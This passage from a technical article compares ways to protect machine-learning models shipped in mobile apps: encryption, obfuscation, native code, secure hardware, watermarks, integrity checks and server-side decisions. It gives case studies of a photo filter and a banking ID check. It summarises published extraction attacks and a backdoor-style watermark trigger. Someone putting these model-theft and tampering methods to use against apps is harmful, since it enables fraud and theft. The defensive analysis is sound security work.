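| Compiling the model into native code | Prevent a copy | Software that rebuilds the network, or running the code as it is | A new app release for every new model |
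| Running part of the model in secure hardware | Prevent a copy | Combining the exposed part with a public model | Slower inference, and help from the phone maker |
| Watermarking | Prove a copy | Copying itself | 0.1 to 13 points of accuracy |
| Checking the app's integrity | Keep out altered apps and models | Copying, or removing the check | Small |
| Deciding on a server | Make a copy harmless | Altered inputs and forged pictures | A connection, server costs, and data that leaves the phone |

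### Encryption

Encrypting the model file takes the least effort. It stops people who only unpack the APK, but not those who read the decrypted model from memory, as Sun and colleagues did.

Extraction has improved since then. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, examined 403 Android apps and found 21 encrypted models. The older method recovered 7 of them. Their method, which also monitors the app's function calls to fill in missing descriptions of the model's inputs and outputs, recovered 19. Extraction took about a minute for each of the two apps with encrypted models that they describe in detail.

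The app decrypts the model only when loading it, so encryption shouldn't slow inference. Memory is a bigger concern for language models. Android can read an unencrypted model file piece by piece as needed, but a decrypted copy usually has to stay entirely in memory. A 4 MB copy hardly matters, but a 2.6 GB copy could stop the app from working on many phones.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation can go well beyond deleting the readable text in a model file. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, describe a tool that makes five changes to a TensorFlow Lite model:

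- it gives every layer a random name;
- it moves the weights out of the model file and into the framework's compiled code;
- it lists false sizes for the layers' outputs;
- it adds false connections between layers;
- it adds layers that do nothing.

The tool then builds a custom version of the framework that can run the result. On ten models, the outputs didn't change. The average time per run on a workstation rose from 108.8 to 110.2 milliseconds, and peak memory rose from 62 to 75 MB. The app grew by 3 to 60 MB, because each renamed layer needs its own copy of the framework's code.

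Ordinary conversion software could read nine or ten of the ten original models but none of the obfuscated ones. The method from *Smart App Attack*, which looks for a similar public model, succeeded on eight of the originals. Moving the weights reduced this number to two by itself. Each of the other changes left it at eight when used alone, so they add little unless the developer also hides the weights.

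The following year, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) defeated this protection in *DynaMO*. The framework has to find the code for each layer by its name, even if the name is meaningless. Their attack software attaches a small program at that point to copy the weights as the layer loads them. To find the fake layers, it replaces each layer in turn with one that passes its input through unchanged, and checks whether the model's output changes. On the same ten models, the attack recovered 98.76% of the weights and took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

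Their remedy, DynaMO, keeps the weights disguised even while the model runs. It multiplies the weights of one layer by a random number and divides those of a later layer by the same number. Suppose the input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 3:

- original: 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3;
- disguised with the factor 0.25: 2 × 0.125 × 12 = 3.

The extra layers are now part of this scaling, so removing them changes the model's output. The share of weights the attack recovered fell to 52.52%. On a Xiaomi 11 Pro, MobileNet took 28.8 milliseconds per picture instead of 28.1, and the object detector SSD took 92.6 instead of 92.3.

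The 52.52% figure overstates the protection because it counts weights that match the original. In the team's tests, the disguised networks gave almost exactly the same answers as the originals. A thief who copied every layer with its disguised weights would therefore have a working model, even if none of those weights matched the originals. The thief would still have to work out what each layer does, and the attack software correctly identified only 58% of the layers. This makes theft harder, but much less so than losing half the weights would.

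### Native code

A developer can go further by compiling the whole model into native code, so that the app contains no model file to find or convert. The code must still carry out the network's arithmetic with the right weights. Sun and colleagues concluded that compiling makes a model harder to rebuild but does not strictly prevent theft.

Several groups have since shown how to rebuild such models. Huang and colleagues list two groups that reconstruct a network's specification from its machine instructions and one that trained a model to infer the network from binary code. *NeuroDeX* has the same goal. A thief may not need to rebuild the model, because they can call the compiled code from another program, just as Ren and colleagues called apps' own functions.

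The closest measurement of how much compiling slows a model comes from ModelObfuscator, which moves only the weights into code. Without the extra layers and connections it can add, its models ran as fast as the originals (108.7 against 108.8 milliseconds). A compiled model is part of the app's code, so developers can't replace it from a server if it is faulty.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the chip that the phone's main operating system can't read. Most phones have TrustZone, a version from the chip designer Arm. If the whole model ran in a TEE, someone with full control of Android would still see only its answers.

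Memory and speed rule out running a whole model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) for most apps. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives TrustZone's typical memory as 10 to 32 MB and notes that it usually has no access to the graphics or neural chip. The largest MobileNet, at 16.9 MB, might fit, but Gemma 4 E2B is 80 times the upper limit. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a whole model can run up to 50 times slower in a TEE.

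Researchers have therefore proposed keeping only part of the model in the TEE and running the rest on the fast chips outside it. Zhang and colleagues tested five such schemes with the settings their designers recommend. They simulated a thief who copied the exposed weights into a public network of the same design, then trained it on some of the app's answers, numbering less than 1% of the examples in the original training set. The table shows the results for ResNet18, an image network that sorts small pictures into 100 classes.

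| What the TEE hides | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| The last layer | 70% |
| The first four layers | 78% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 75% |
| A random 20% of the layers, with the other weights rescaled | 79% |
| The simple steps between the main layers, with the main layers' weights scrambled | 79% |
| Everything | 15% |

Across three networks and four image datasets, copies of the partly hidden models were 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as copies made from a model's outputs alone. Copies of unprotected models were also 4.28 times as accurate. Hiding parts of the model gave little protection because the developer had trained the whole network on private data, which left traces in every layer. To limit theft as much as hiding the whole model would, four of the schemes needed to run an average of 82 to 95% of the model's arithmetic inside the TEE, and the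 fifth has no setting to adjust that share.

Zhang and colleagues propose TEESlice, in which the developer chooses what to protect before training rather than after. A public network stays unchanged outside the TEE, so the exposed part contains nothing private. The developer trains small additional pieces on the private data, and only these pieces and some simple steps run inside the TEE, which encrypts whatever it sends out. TEESlice ran about 5% of the arithmetic inside the TEE, and stolen copies were about as poor as when the whole model was hidden. Accuracy hardly changed on average, but ResNet18 lost 3 points on the pictures in the table.

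Speed is still a problem. On a desktop computer, ResNet18 processed 289 pictures per second without protection, 8 when it ran entirely inside the TEE, and 47 to 65 with TEESlice. The team didn't time it on a phone. They also assumed that the app reveals only the model's final label, as they had found in 24 popular apps. But the code around the model often receives much more. Most of the apps that Ren and colleagues could use returned detailed numbers, so the developer would have to move that code into the TEE too.

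Later work extends this approach to larger models. *AegisGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) protects selected adapters and reports half to a third of the delay of earlier partial schemes, with a quarter of the TEE memory. Scrambling the weights outside the TEE remains risky. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the scrambled weights in one scheme, and *Game of Arrows* (2025) finds that such lightweight scrambling methods for language models share a weakness, a similarity in the direction of the weights. Multiplying a list of weights by one number doesn't change its direction, so DynaMO's scaling may have the same weakness.

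Other designs hide the whole model and still let it use the fast chips. ASGARD runs it in a protected virtual machine with direct access to the neural chip. On an Android board, models ran almost as fast as they did unprotected, and one object detector ran 1.36% faster because the team had reduced switches in and out of the protected area. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) measured 17 to 22% more work per inference with a newer Arm technology. No available hardware supported that technology when Moon and colleagues wrote. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) designed a TrustZone system for language models that restores the weights in a pipeline and shares the neural chip with ordinary software.

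An app developer can't adopt any of these designs alone, because they depend on system software that the phone maker controls. Android's AI seal also uses a protected virtual machine, but Google built it to guard users' data. ASGARD doesn't protect against hardware tampering, which a thief who owns the phone can do.

### Watermarks

A watermark lets a model's owner recognise a copy later, even inside another company's app, but it doesn't prevent copying. The owner makes the model return a chosen wrong label for any picture that contains a secret trigger, such as a small square in one corner. If a suspect app gives the same wrong label for pictures with the trigger, it probably contains the model.

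THEMIS adds such a mark to a finished model without training it further. It runs pictures containing the trigger through the model and records the score for each label. It then swaps two scores so that the chosen label scores highest, and calculates the last-layer weights that would produce the new scores. Huang and colleagues intend it for app stores, which could mark models on behalf of developers who lack the skill to do it themselves.

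They watermarked the models of 327 of their 403 apps (81%), meaning that the app kept running and responded to the trigger. That figure doesn't cover accuracy, which the team measured separately on 12 combinations of network and data. Accuracy fell by less than 1 point if the store had plenty of suitable pictures, and by 4 to 13 points if it had none and had to generate them. Developers have their own training data, so they could add a watermark with a much smaller loss of accuracy than a store could.

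The trigger is a backdoor, and anyone who learns it can use it. In the skin cancer app that the team marked, the trigger makes the model give a melanoma a different, usually harmless, diagnosis. The owner also has to query the suspect app and see its answers, which is difficult if the copy runs deep inside another product. And a match is only evidence for a complaint or lawsuit, which costs money and may fail if the thief is in another country.

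### Integrity checks

An app can compare its signature with the developer's when it starts, and compare the model's hash with the expected one before loading it. For a file of a few megabytes, both checks should take a small fraction of a second. They make it harder to distribute a modified app or replace a downloaded model, but they don't prevent copying the model.

Huang and colleagues say they couldn't mark 76 of their apps because the apps either were protected against repackaging or used encryption that they couldn't undo. There were only two encrypted models that they couldn't extract, so repackaging protection seems to explain nearly all the failures, or about 18% of the apps.

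An attacker can remove a check that runs on their own phone, but a check that a server enforces is harder to get past. The server can, for instance, refuse requests from phones that fail an integrity test like the one Daredevil uses.

### Moving the decision to a server

A developer can also keep the important model on a server and use the phone only for supporting work. Nobody can then extract that model from the app or replace it with an altered one, and a forged message from the phone no longer determines the outcome.

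Attackers can still send altered pictures and learn from the answers, but a limit on attempts slows them down. The attack on the dash-cam app needed 50,000 queries. At five attempts a day, one account would take 27 years to send that many. An attacker with thousands of accounts, or with a similar public model to practise on, would need far less time. Users lose the privacy and offline use that were the reasons for putting models on phones.

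### If the owner controls the phone

Someone with enough control over a phone can watch everything its software does, so no software defence can hide a model permanently. Huang and colleagues call the problem "theoretically unsolvable" without system-level protections. The usual reply is that a defence only has to make stealing the model more expensive than the alternatives.

The prices Sun and colleagues collected can be used to test this reply. An engineer paid $145,000 a year costs about $560 per working day, so a thief who could license a facial-feature kit for $10,000 gains nothing if extracting the model takes more than 18 days. For offline face recognition at $50,000 a year, the limit is 90 days. The attacks took minutes, although the researchers had first spent much longer writing the software. Once someone publishes such software, the next thief pays almost nothing. Protections can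 also fail quickly; for example, the attack on ModelObfuscator appeared little more than a year after the tool.

The reply is therefore persuasive for cheap models and casual copying, where the risk of a lawsuit also deters companies that could buy a licence. It is weak for valuable models, and weaker still when an attacker wants the model only as a means to commit fraud. In those cases the developer should ask what happens after the protection fails.

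### A photo filter

Suppose a photo filter uses a public MobileNet to find faces and then draws glasses on them. A thief gains nothing by extracting the network, because anyone can download it. A user who fools the network only causes the glasses to be drawn in the wrong place. The realistic threat is a tampered-with version of the app that carries the developer's name.

Obfuscation would be technically feasible, but the file it would hide is already public. On the Xiaomi phone, DynaMO would raise the time per picture from 28.1 to 28.8 milliseconds, still fast enough for video at 30 frames per second. It would also raise memory use from 24 to 39 MB and, judging by ModelObfuscator's figures, make the app about 9 MB larger.

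Signature and hash checks are enough here, as long as the developer downloads any new model over a secure connection and stores it where other apps can't change it. If the developer had trained a distinctive style that rivals wanted, the overhead of encrypting a 10 MB file would be small enough to justify, even though a determined thief could undo the encryption.

### Identity documents in a banking app

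Suppose a bank opens accounts by asking people to photograph an identity card and then their face. One model finds the card in the picture, a second checks whether it is genuine, a third checks that a live person is in front of the camera, and a fourth compares that person's face with the one on the card. Sun and colleagues extracted models for identity cards and live-person checks from real apps, so the bank should assume that a fraudster can study any model it ships in its app.

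If all four models run on the phone and the app sends the bank a message that the checks succeeded, the fraudster can practise on a copy until a forged card passes, change the model, or skip the models and forge the message. Obfuscation slows only the first of these attacks. Watermarking the model that judges the card would do harm, because it would add a secret pattern that changes the verdict.

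Secure hardware wouldn't solve the problem either. The delay would be tolerable for a check that happens once, because even if MobileNet's 28 milliseconds rose fiftyfold, it would take only 1.4 seconds. But the bank can't install its own secure code on every maker's phones. The camera picture would also still pass through software that the fraudster controls, so the fraudster could substitute a false picture even if the model were perfectly hidden.

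The bank could instead run only the card detection on the phone. An SSD detector needs 92 milliseconds per picture on the Xiaomi phone, so it can check about ten pictures a second and tell the user to move closer or avoid glare. Obfuscating it would add 0.3 milliseconds to the running time and about 24 MB to the app, which is hard to justify for a model that only finds rectangles.

The app then uploads the best pictures. A 1 MB picture takes 1.6 seconds to upload over a 5-megabit connection, which is acceptable when someone opens an account. The server checks the card, compares the faces and limits the number of attempts. It can ask for an unpredictable movement, such as turning the head to one side, so that an old recording fails. It can also compare the card with earlier applications and send doubtful cases to a person for review.

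Integrity checks still help, because a request from a modified app is a reason for suspicion, but the bank should treat a passed check as one piece of evidence among several. It can't be certain that the camera photographed a real card. The bank now holds identity pictures that a data breach could expose, and it should delete them as soon as its legal duties allow.
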